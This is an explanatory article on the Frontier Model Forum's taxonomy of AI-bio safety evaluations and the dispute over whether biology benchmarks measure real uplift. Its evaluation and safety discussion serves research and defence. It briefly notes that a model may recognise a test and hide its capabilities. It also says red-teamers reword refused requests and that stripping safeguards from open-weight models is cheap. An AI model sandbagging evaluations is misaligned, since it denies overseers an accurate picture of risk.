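# The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy of AI-bio safety evaluations and the dispute over biology benchmarks

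## What the Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy says

AI-bio safety evaluations test what an AI model can do in biology. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers run them to judge whether a model could help someone cause biological harm. On 20 December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, published *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief that sorts these tests by method and by the kind of ability they measure. The Forum wanted to give a young field a common vocabulary. It took no position on which tests deserve the most weight. Researchers have argued over that since, mostly about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, usually graded automatically, that evaluators can use to compare models.

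Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* list. In mid-2025 the Forum's *Membership* list still contained only those six firms. The Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* seeks shared views on threat models (accounts of who might do harm with a model, and how), evaluations, safeguards and the level of ability that should trigger safeguards. It relies on biosecurity experts at the member firms and on outside scientists. It publishes only after expert review, because a paper on AI and biological weapons can itself help someone who intends harm. The firms whose models are tested therefore helped shape the definitions, along with outside experts.

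### The question behind the tests

All of these tests try to establish whether a model could help someone create a biological threat. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at RAND, a US think tank, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), "You can't test biology end to end", because no one can let a participant build a weapon. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she describes information from a model as one small step on a long path that also includes materials, production and release. Evaluators can only take what she calls "snapshots" of parts of that path. Even these cost more than tests in computer security, which can run entirely in software. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a group that evaluates models for developers, told The Irish Times that detecting a jump in biology would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments", in which people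 physically handle biological materials.

Evaluators want a snapshot to measure uplift, which is how much more people can achieve with an AI model than with other resources, such as internet search. The comparison matters because much information about biological weapons is already public. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that accurately repeats public information is unlikely to change what an attacker can do, though they also count a large saving of time as uplift.

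Uplift can take the form of a difference or of a ratio, and the two can point in different directions. Suppose, to invent an example, that 40 beginners attempt a harmless laboratory task, 20 with a model and 20 with internet search only. Six succeed with the model and three without it:

- difference: 30% − 15% = 15 percentage points
- ratio: 30% ÷ 15% = 2

On an easier task, 15 of 20 succeed with the model and 12 of 20 without it. The difference is again 15 points (75% − 60%), but the ratio drops to 1.25. On a very hard task, the model might raise success from 1% to 3%, which triples the rate but adds only two points. The difference is the number of extra successes to expect per hundred attempts, while the ratio is the proportional change and is undefined if nobody in the comparison group succeeds. Readers therefore need the starting rate to interpret a claim that a model "doubles" success.

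### Methods and domains

The Forum recognises three main evaluation methods, one of which is the benchmark. It defines a benchmark evaluation as a set of safety-relevant questions or tasks that tests a model's capabilities and shows how answers differ across models. Evaluators should be able to repeat it easily. A knowledge benchmark asks for facts or explanations, in multiple-choice or open form. A capability benchmark gives a task to an agent, meaning a model that plans and uses software tools by itself. The Forum also counts tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests as benchmarks.

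In a red-team exercise, people, usually experts, act as attackers and try to get harmful help from a model. They can press on a weak answer, reword a refused request, or follow an idea that comes up in the conversation. The Forum values the method for testing safeguards under pressure and for finding risks that nobody had thought to write a question about. The testers' freedom also makes the results hard to repeat, because no two teams will have the same conversation.

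A controlled study examines people, whereas benchmarks and red-team exercises examine the model. Researchers usually assign participants at random to work with either the model or existing tools such as internet search, then compare how well each group does. This method is the only one of the three that measures uplift directly. The Forum allows for studies in silico (on a computer or on paper, with no physical experiment) and in a wet lab.

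The other axis of the taxonomy is the domain, or what the test is about. Scientific knowledge covers general biological facts and concepts. Scientific reasoning covers multi-step research work, such as writing a literature review or interpreting a figure. Neither is specific to weapons. Hazardous biological knowledge is, and the Forum divides it into the steps by which someone might create and use a biological threat:

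1. Ideation: forming or judging ideas, including from past programmes and attacks.
2. Design: working out a new or altered agent, possibly with specialised software.
3. Acquisition: getting hold of materials and equipment.
4. Build: producing the agent.
5. Release: planning how it would reach a population.
6. Amplify: worsening the social effects of an attack, for instance through a deception campaign, without changing its physical effects.

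For each step, a test may look for direct knowledge or for tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to put into words and that people usually gain by practice. The Forum ties tacit knowledge to troubleshooting, or whether the model can help when a step goes wrong. Such know-how is awkward to test with written questions, and a good part of the later dispute over benchmarks is about whether these questions can measure it.

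In the last domain, automated processes, evaluators test whether a model can independently carry out steps of biological research or weapons development, in a virtual environment or in the physical world.

Biosafety tests also differ in when evaluators run them. Most come after a model's main training and before the developer adds safeguards, to show the model's full ability. Safeguard evaluations come afterwards and measure what harmful knowledge or capability still gets through. The December brief classifies safeguard evaluations inconsistently, once as a type of benchmark and once as a class of domain test. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a general companion piece published the same day, is clearer because it separates the two kinds of evaluation by purpose. Safeguard evaluations test the model with its safeguards in place, while "maximal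 capability" evaluations look for the upper limit of what a model can do and may use any available means of elicitation, such as further training, careful prompting and added tools.

Readers of a test result need to know whether the model's safeguards were on. A model that refuses most questions will score badly on a biology benchmark, whatever it knows. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) say that a known problem is publishing only the results obtained with safeguards on. Those results make the model look less dangerous than it would if someone bypassed the safeguards. Guerra's team at RAND found that removing the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, was "pretty trivial and low-cost".

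### The grid applied to published tests

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed 18 language models, and one of its general tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Ackerman and colleagues describe WMDP as a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity. RAND's 2024 red-team study looked at the operational risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks. McCaslin and colleagues note that Anthropic's model report for Claude 4 includes a controlled trial of AI assistance with weapons acquisition and planning. In June 2026, Jeffrey Lee and colleagues at RAND tested whether agents can select and use specialised biological software.

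The Forum labels tests by method only, so the domains below are a matter of judgement.

| Test | Method | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Benchmark | Scientific knowledge, with some reasoning |
| WMDP | Benchmark | Hazardous biological knowledge |
| RAND red-team study (2024) | Red-team exercise and controlled study | Hazardous biological knowledge |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 trial | Controlled study | Hazardous biological knowledge, mainly acquisition |
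| RAND agent test (2026) | Closest to a capability benchmark | Automated processes |

The taxonomy's cells are large, so two tests can share one and still differ a great deal in what a high score would mean. The Virology Capabilities Test, whose 322 questions with images concern practical troubleshooting in virus research, is in the same cell as WMDP. OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA, the laboratory-protocol part of the LAB-Bench benchmark, from multiple-choice into open questions to make it "harder and more realistic", and the new version is in the same cell as the old one.

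In an appendix, the Frontier Model Forum lists 18 public documents that describe or mention such tests, and it calls the list non-exhaustive. Twelve include benchmarks, six include red-teaming and six include controlled studies. Six documents are counted twice because they combine two methods. Seven rely on benchmarks alone. Of the six documents with controlled studies, five come from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and one comes from RAND. Two of the six are Meta documents on neighbouring versions of Llama, so there may be fewer separate experiments than documents.

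The appendix has no column showing whether any of the six studies took place in a wet lab. None of the titles mentions laboratory work, although a model card's title would be unlikely to. This is a gap in the taxonomy, because a developer can truthfully use "controlled study" whether volunteers wrote a plan at a desk or spent weeks handling cultures. Having volunteers write a plan doesn't test whether they would run into contamination, clumsy technique or the many other problems that can make correct instructions fail at the bench.

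The Forum also does not rank the methods. It lists both quizzes and randomised trials as types of evaluation, but gives no guidance on what to conclude when their results disagree. That is defensible in a first attempt at definitions, and the Forum said it would do more work, starting by mapping specific threat models onto the taxonomy to find gaps in the existing tests.

Ackerman and colleagues give an example of what such a mapping could reveal. A model might fail 75% of the tacit-knowledge questions in a benchmark, while its correct answers to the other 25% together provide fairly complete instructions for one dangerous task. The average score would then understate the risk, and only someone who had tied each question to a step in a threat model would notice.

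As of September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum listed no publication under that description. Secrecy may be the reason, although the Forum has not said so. In March 2025, its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* reserved "fully specified threat models" for trusted networks, which would keep a detailed mapping out of public view. The nearest public equivalent is a framework by Ackerman and colleagues, from a project that the Forum supported through its AI Safety Fund, according to its *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. The framework covers only bacterial threats. It breaks a threat into broad categories, elements and tasks, then derives from each task the queries an attacker might have and the prompts that would put those queries to a model. Every prompt can be traced back to a step in an attack, including steps that are not strictly biological, such as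 target selection.

The Forum has used the taxonomy more than anyone else. Other researchers have used it mainly as a reference. Ackerman and colleagues quote its definition of a benchmark, and McCaslin and colleagues refer readers to it in a footnote for an overview of methods. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which builds on a framework from Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI, also cites it.

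### From taxonomy to thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief dated 12 May 2025, addresses what the tests are supposed to decide, which the taxonomy had not covered. Developers' safety frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of ability set in advance at which a developer commits to further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Forum compared its members' frameworks and found slight variations on one core threshold, which it calls "non-expert uplift". A model crosses this threshold when it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources.

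Much depends on terms that the firms have not precisely defined. Every version qualifies the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement about what counts. The baseline also varies. Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools available in 2021, and Amazon with whatever research and tools were publicly available at the time of the test. If, hypothetically, 10% of novices succeed with the tools of 2021, 20% with today's search engines and 30% with the model, the uplift is 20 percentage points against the old baseline and 10 against the new one. Fixing the year keeps the baseline constant as general resources improve, but the Forum doubts that this will work in the long run and leaves the choice open.

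The brief gives more guidance on evidence than the taxonomy did. The Forum holds that a single evaluation is unlikely to show unequivocally whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it asks developers to decide on cumulative evidence from several. It lists abilities that together would strongly indicate a model has crossed it: generating or assessing ideas for a threat, helping with acquisition, helping with design and formulation, helping with release, and carrying out biological research autonomously. These closely follow the taxonomy's steps but omit amplification. An appendix matches evaluation methods to abilities. Benchmarks, together with representative laboratory tasks, suit testing whether a model holds harmful knowledge, can conduct research autonomously or can speed up relevant workflows. Red-teaming with biosafety experts suits testing ideation. Uplift studies suit testing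 whether a model helps non-experts troubleshoot protocols, and they may also help assess acquisition and release.

The Forum does not present this as a ranking, and it says the right combination of evidence remains unclear. But the shared threshold concerns what non-experts can do with a model compared with what they can do without it, and the uplift study is the only method in the appendix that makes that comparison. Using a benchmark score to judge whether a model meets the threshold requires assuming that a model that answers well will also enable its user to succeed.

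The Forum also concedes in the brief that informational uplift alone "may not be sufficient" to overcome the practical requirements of creating a threat, such as access to a wet lab and dangerous materials. It therefore wants developers to treat the threshold mainly as a trigger for further risk assessment or safeguards. In June 2025 the Forum announced that it was funding a large wet-lab study of novices with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. In July, in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), it set out safeguards within AI systems and stressed the need for measures in wider society to complement them.

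A year later, on 31 July 2026, the Forum published *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, which concerns agents that operate specialised biological software, such as models trained on genetic data. The Forum worries that an agent and its tools may together have abilities that evaluators miss when they test either alone. An agent could let a novice use software that once required both biological and computing expertise, and it could help an expert design something more harmful than the expert could alone. The Forum cites the RAND agent test as a sign that agents can already do the initial work of choosing and running such tools.

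It therefore asks for evaluations of agents and tools together. These should cover autonomous tool use, long workflows, and whether an agent can rebuild a restricted tool from published papers or restore abilities that a developer deliberately filtered out. In 2024 this was the automated-processes domain, which had only a short entry and now has its own brief. Such tests can run in software, so they cost far less than a wet-lab study, but they don't cover physical work. The Forum expects that limit to shift if agents gain access to cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers on their instructions.

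## The case that knowledge benchmarks do not measure real-world help

Critics of biology benchmarks mostly respond to developers' published test results, and none seems to address the Frontier Model Forum's brief by name. Ackerman and colleagues come closest, since they quote the Forum's definition of a benchmark before arguing that existing benchmarks give only a partial assessment of risk. The Forum describes benchmarks as aiming to provide "baseline indications" of what models can do. The critics accept that much, but they object when a developer treats those indications as evidence of what a person could do with the model's help.

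Ackerman and colleagues argue partly that different attackers would ask a model for different help. A state programme would ask about cutting-edge techniques, while a small extremist cell would ask how to get hold of any agent at all. Ackerman and colleagues think benchmarks such as WMDP lean towards sophisticated threats, although low-skilled attackers are more likely to try and have more to gain from a model. They also warn that many questions in a large set may depend on one underlying ability, so a model that improves in that ability would seem to improve on 10 or 20 questions at once.

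The fullest critique comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the model reports of eight developers. Four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing by June 2025 about whether they had run biorisk evaluations. Meta reported testing Llama 4 but gave almost no details. Ho and Berg defined benchmarks narrowly, as closed questions with automatic grading. By their count, benchmarks made up about 40% of the evaluations at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind.

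These percentages come from very few tests: four of ten for Claude Opus 4, two of four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and four of five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The narrow definition also lowers them. Counting the one OpenAI test with open-ended questions and automatic grading would raise OpenAI's share to three of four.

### What the three common benchmarks test

Developers most often used WMDP, parts of LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test. Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than the other two.

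WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Academics and consultants first worked out how an attacker might use a model, then wrote four-option questions about the knowledge involved, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, did not want to publish a dangerous question set, so they asked about knowledge that comes before the hazardous material, is close to it or forms one component of it. They also wanted to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg suspect that this is why many of the questions read like a science quiz and have little to do with practical laboratory work.

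A model that guesses at random will score about 25% on WMDP, and a model may score higher by exploiting the format. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous material out of training data, takes steps to separate real knowledge from such shortcuts. Li and colleagues note that their questions on building an agent mostly cover knowledge that a low-skilled person can readily find online, so even correct answers that reflect real knowledge are weak evidence of uplift. They also concede that a high-scoring model is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps.

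FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for science, made LAB-Bench to test whether a model would be a useful research assistant. For the ProtocolQA part, it took published laboratory protocols, planted an error in each and asked models how to fix the procedure. Ho and Berg doubt that planted errors resemble the ones people make. They also point out that someone with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol. When a person follows a correct protocol and still fails, the problem is usually in how they carried it out. OpenAI has since built TroubleshootingBench, which is closer to that situation. Scientists wrote down 52 protocols that they had used themselves and that are not available online, then described realistic mistakes in carrying them out.

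The Virology Capabilities Test is harder to dismiss. Virologists who had doctorates or were working towards them wrote and reviewed its 322 questions, which SecureBio meant to be impossible to answer by searching the internet. Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Guessing therefore helps far less than on WMDP, because a question with four statements has 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible answers, assuming at least one is true, and a question with ten has 1,023.

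SecureBio gave the test to 36 virologists. Even with internet access, they averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, higher than 94% of the experts, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 55.8% for the model OpenAI released in September.

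Ho and Berg accept that beating experts on this test lends special credibility to the claim that models could help an amateur. They still hesitate to infer uplift from that result, with good reason. The expert who wrote each question had already noticed what matters in the experiment and described it in the right terms, which a beginner would have to do alone. The questions also come one at a time, whereas a real user would go back and forth with the model for days or weeks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) makes the same criticism of most earlier biology benchmark studies, which tested a model's knowledge with a single query.

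The experts' own scores are also a reason for caution. Working virologists correctly answered fewer than one in four questions in their own fields, yet they can evidently do virology. At work they can repeat an experiment, ask a colleague or try something else, and the test measures none of this. It probably measures something useful to laboratory work, but the ability to do that work must include much more.

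The same gap appeared when SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026. The model scored higher than any human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, staff scientists who used a version without safeguards found that it gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, but still needed human input because its judgement was limited.

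### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that their results no longer show which is better. Ho and Berg judged WMDP and the LAB-Bench subsets largely saturated by June 2025. On most of the public biology benchmarks they looked at, models scored below the experts in early 2023 but had since clearly passed them.

A near-perfect score on a knowledge benchmark could mean that models can now help amateurs build weapons, or that the questions were always easier than that work or different from it. A saturated test also cannot show whether the next model is more dangerous than the last one, because the score has almost no room left to rise.

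Saturation can also depend on the format of the questions. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model had to choose a single correct answer. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared this with SecureBio's later results in a harder format, where o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have thought the newer model was no better at virology.

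Developers also use "saturated" loosely. Anthropic applied it to the Virology Capabilities Test in its Claude 4 report because the model had passed the expert average. Ho and Berg think this was a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8%. The test could be saturated at that level only if more than half of its questions were faulty, which is hard to believe. A test becomes useless for comparing models only when they reach the top of its scale, and they can pass the expert average well before that.

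The evidence had become mixed by September 2026, as OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show. OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model could give novices meaningful help, and compares each score with a reference score based on expert performance. Because the model refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculates an upper bound on its score by counting refusals as successes.

| Test | Expert mark | GPT-6 Astra | Refusals counted as successes |
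|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI concludes that the model exceeds the expert mark on three of the four tests. Without the adjustment for refusals, it would do so on two. OpenAI may retire the last two tests in the table because it suspects that they are saturated or close to it, even though the model's unadjusted score on TroubleshootingBench is below 50%. The model remains below the experts only on ProtocolQA, which Ho and Berg consider artificial and less challenging than the virology test. The change from multiple-choice to open questions probably explains much of that shortfall.

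### Why the critics still supported precautions

Weak evidence that a model is dangerous is different from evidence that it is safe. This distinction mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of stricter protections designed for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain weapons, including biological ones, and use them. Anthropic said it had clearly ruled out this ability in every earlier model but could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4. It did not claim that the model had the ability.

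Ho and Berg largely agreed with the decision. They found no strong evidence in the existing tests that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. But they thought the evidence was lacking mainly because the tests reveal so little, and that the results so far make the risk plausible. OpenAI reasons similarly about GPT-6 Astra. It treats the model as highly capable in biology as a precaution, and says further wet-lab studies may change this conclusion.

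That reasoning supports safeguards of moderate cost but is less convincing for more expensive ones. Luca Righetti, now at the research organisation GovAI, started from this point in August 2024 and described a pattern in which each test is reassuring only until a model passes it. The UK AI Safety Institute had asked experts to write biology questions that a web search would not answer, and models did as well as PhD students who could spend an hour on each. Sceptics could reply that knowing facts is different from being able to work with protocols. FutureHouse then tested models on faulty protocols, and they did much worse than PhD researchers, although the researchers could use tools and the models could not. If the models had passed, sceptics could have replied that a layperson might not know what to ask or might lack the hands-on skill to follow the advice.

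Righetti feared that by 2025 or 2026 models would match experts on every existing test of dangerous biology, while many decision-makers would still consider the evidence too weak to justify a costly response such as pausing development. The first prediction has largely come true. The record on the second is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards without waiting for proof, but those safeguards cost far less than the pause he had in mind.

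Righetti proposed starting from the most convincing test imaginable and working backwards. In that test, non-experts would each get $50,000 and perhaps three months to produce a relatively harmless virus from start to finish in a secure laboratory. Half would have an AI mentor, and the rest would have only the internet. Righetti wanted everyone to agree beforehand on which results would justify action, but he admitted this was difficult. It is not obvious whether 5% or 50% of the participants would have to succeed.

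Even this trial would leave out access to a well-equipped laboratory, which many sceptics consider decisive. Work with synthetic viruses requires such a laboratory, and setting one up is expensive and hard to do without attracting attention. Ho and Berg found that existing tests cover this access marginally at best, and being able to plan how to get into a laboratory does not mean being able to get into one. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a broader critique of the field's methods, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues also want assessments to cover the whole chain, including materials and facilities.

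Those more worried about the risk answer that many people already have access to a laboratory, and that some weapons may not require one. This is fair, but it changes the threat from an isolated amateur to someone with a job or a place at a university. The objection about laboratory access also applies to wet-lab studies, because the organisers provide the laboratory and participants never have to find one.

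### Secrecy

Outsiders can at least read sample questions from WMDP, but Ho and Berg found so little information about many of the other tests that they had to take the developers' word for the results. They note that developers might have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra safety work.

Their main example is Anthropic's controlled trial of Claude Opus 4, which was text-based and involved no laboratory work. Anthropic gave the baseline, which was the performance of people with internet access only, as 25%. It set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times the baseline:

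5 × 25% = 125%

If scores stop at 100%, the largest possible gain over the baseline is fourfold, and no model could ever cross the threshold. The figure makes sense only if participants can score more than 100%, and Anthropic did not publish the range. It also gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 without a clear explanation of how this related to the factor of five. Ho and Berg suggest a formula that would reconcile the two:

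raw uplift = (score with the model − score without it) ÷ score with the model

A raw uplift of 0.8 then means that people without the model score one fifth as much as people with it. Readers should not have to work this out themselves, particularly for a trial that, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, showed notable uplift and contributed to the decision to apply the stricter protections. The paper also criticises earlier uplift studies for their small size, with as few as 8 to 10 participants in some cases.

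Three months before Ho and Berg wrote, the Frontier Model Forum had set out a reason for developers to withhold some details. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* divides information by who should see it. The public should learn the research question, the general method, who took part, how well they did and the study's limitations. In-depth methods, detailed analysis and the techniques used to enhance a model should go only to trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers. Specific vulnerabilities and private datasets should stay with the developer or those responsible for managing the risk. Many of the experts consulted wanted enhancement techniques to be public too, but the Forum did not find enough agreement.

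The Forum says that the detailed methods of uplift studies should be shared only within trusted networks or kept private. As a result, the public is least likely to see the details of the one method that measures uplift directly. These disclosure tiers do not justify the missing score range, because the Forum also asks developers to explain publicly how they calculate their results, in enough detail for readers to assess them, unless those details would reveal capabilities open to misuse.

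STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, addresses part of this conflict. They worked with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies to develop its 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. The criteria cover, for example, how many questions a test has, how the developer graded the answers, how human experts performed and what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

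Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard, so the results are a baseline, not a measure of compliance. Of the 23 criteria compared, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and the other seven were met by none. No report included a sample benchmark question, a full account of elicitation or a statement of what evidence would overturn the developer's conclusions. In March 2025 the Forum had asked for one example question in every public benchmark report, with hazardous details removed if necessary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all Forum members, published their reports after that date.

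Some reporting has improved since Ho and Berg complained that OpenAI gave no clear thresholds for individual tests. The GPT-6 Astra report states a threshold for each of the four tests in the table and explains where it came from. But better reporting does not make a quiz more like laboratory work, and McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM addresses the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. Its criteria also apply only to benchmarks. For uplift studies, the team has so far offered preliminary guidance in an appendix.

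## The case for keeping benchmarks

In SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, Jasper Götting accepts much of the critics' case but still defends benchmarks. He agrees that laboratory studies of uplift would provide the strongest evidence, but he thinks nobody can run them often enough to keep up with new models. SecureBio has a stake in the dispute because it builds biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and runs them on developers' models before release.

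Götting defends a wider class of tests than the critics mostly attack. By "evals" he means anything that measures a model's ability in silico, including multiple-choice exams, questioning by experts over many turns (which the Forum would call red-teaming), and long tasks that agents work through in a simulated research environment. He finds a test of whether an agent can redesign a pathogen's genome more convincing than a multiple-choice test of college virology. Someone could therefore agree with most of his essay and still give little weight to WMDP.

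### A ranking of evidence

Götting ranks evidence in four tiers, whereas the Forum did not rank its methods. The bottom tier is theoretical arguments, which include lessons from failed weapons programmes, interviews with experts and forecasting exercises. These arguments brought many people into the field, including Götting, and justified spending on better evidence, but they rarely persuade sceptics.

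Evaluations form the second tier and real-world uplift studies the third. Götting compares evaluations to the test-tube stage of drug development, which provides stronger evidence than reasoning about how a drug should work but weaker evidence than a clinical trial. The fourth tier is an actual AI-enabled attack or near miss. Even that might not be conclusive, because he expects the first offenders to be people who could almost have managed without AI. Investigators would then have to show that the model made the difference.

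Uplift studies can mislead too. They may miss a real effect if researchers recruit too few people, set a task that is too hard, or fail to keep AI out of the comparison group now that so many ordinary products include it. Even a sound study of novices may not reassure an official who worries about people with some training.

Götting concedes that evaluations have seven failings, which do not all distort scores in the same direction. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. A model may also recognise a test and hide what it can do, and its developer may prefer a low score because it avoids the cost of extra safeguards.

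Leaked answers can raise a model's score, because the model can repeat what it saw in training. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk in WMDP, where many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that models had probably trained on.

The critics' complaint is closest to the problem of construct validity, and Götting admits that the link between scores and potential harm is poorly understood. A small rise in score could also bring a sudden jump in a model's usefulness, as happened when programming agents became good enough for real work. The most realistic tests are often too dangerous to publish, which limits outside scrutiny. Saturation worries him less, because benchmark builders can run an old test and its harder successor on the same models to keep a continuous record.

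### Cost and speed

Götting estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while an uplift study with enough participants costs millions. WMDP falls within his range for benchmarks, since Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on its 4,157 questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, or roughly $48 a question. Running a finished benchmark on a new model costs a fraction of what it costs to develop. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it could compare the model with every earlier one it had tested. GPT-5.6 Sol set a new high on three of the four knowledge benchmarks.

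Time is a bigger obstacle to laboratory studies than money. A few million dollars is a lot for a university group, but the largest AI developers could pay for more studies than they do. They cannot easily make the studies faster. Götting thinks researchers might manage one a year, and developers may have replaced the model by the time researchers have recruited participants, run the experiment and analysed the results.

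A reader commenting on Götting's essay points out that if one model gives uplift, its more capable successors presumably do too. But a finding of no uplift can be relied on only until a better model appears. Benchmarks are therefore most useful after a laboratory study finds no uplift, as a cheap way to measure how much models have improved since.

Running a benchmark cheaply and often does not make its scores more meaningful. It may still test the wrong ability, so the cost argument depends on the other two arguments.

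### Ruling a risk out

A model cannot give a user knowledge that it lacks, so it can be reassuring when a model fails a test even though evaluators did their best to draw the knowledge out. A passing result is much weaker evidence of danger, because the user would also need the right sequence of steps, materials and practical skill.

Some invented figures show the size of this asymmetry. Suppose that 10% of new models could really help a novice, and that 95% of those pass a certain benchmark. Suppose that 60% of the harmless models pass as well, because the questions are easier than the work. The probability that a model is dangerous is then:

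- after a fail: (10% × 5%) ÷ (10% × 5% + 90% × 40%) ≈ 1.4%
- after a pass: (10% × 95%) ÷ (10% × 95% + 90% × 60%) ≈ 15%

A fail lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1.4%, while a pass raises it only to about 15%. But a fail is less reassuring if the testers prompt the model poorly. If poor prompting made 30% of dangerous models fail instead of 5%, the probability after a fail would be 7.7%.

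Götting stresses that a false all-clear does far more harm than a false alarm, which leads only to unnecessary precautions. If the false all-clear were 100 times as harmful, a developer should apply safeguards whenever the probability of danger exceeded 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. In the example, the probability remains above that level even after the well-run test. The developer would need a second test with different weaknesses, which supports the Forum's call for cumulative evidence.

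Developers differ in how hard they try to bring out a model's abilities. For its August 2026 update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran capability tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". The setting is sensible, but a user with better tools or prompts might still exceed that bound. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers an open-weight coding model. Meta assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not test what happens when someone retrains the model for harm. This is a serious omission because anyone can download and modify the model.

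Another difficulty is that few capable models now do badly on these benchmarks. Even Code World Model, which is fairly small, scored 23.8% on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, against 22% for human experts, so its score cannot rule out dangerous capabilities. Meta argued instead that the model was no more capable than three open-weight models already available, so releasing it would add little risk. Benchmarks are well suited to that comparison, but the comparison does not show whether the existing models are already dangerous.

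When a model fails a benchmark, the result also applies only to the knowledge tested. Li and colleagues made this point in 2024 about developers' private evaluations, which examined a few specific routes to harm and so could not show that a model was safe for the others.

### Why test knowledge when other obstacles remain

Li and colleagues anticipated the objection that equipment and materials, rather than knowledge, limit attackers. They gave three reasons for testing knowledge anyway. Laboratory automation, outsourcing and community laboratories may reduce these other obstacles. Some knowledge helps people overcome them. Knowledge of more dangerous agents also raises the expected harm, even if the obstacles remain unchanged.

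The second reason is the strongest because it answers the objection directly, whereas the first is a forecast. The third holds only if the attacker has some chance of success, because expected harm is roughly the probability of success multiplied by the damage. If that probability is zero, a more harmful agent adds no expected harm.

"The WMDP Benchmark" also tests whether its publishable questions can stand in for hazardous ones. The researchers had removed 122 biology questions during development as too sensitive. Two open-weight models scored about the same on this private set as on the public one, both before and after the researchers made them "unlearn" hazardous material. This is decent evidence that WMDP scores track knowledge more dangerous than the public questions contain, but it is not evidence about laboratory success, because the private questions were of the same kind.

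Li and colleagues suggested a modest use for the score, as a screening test. A model that scored above some threshold would go on to fuller evaluation, such as red-teaming by biosecurity experts. Most of the critics' objections do not apply to this use, because a screening test can be worth running even if it raises many false alarms.

### Correlates of uplift

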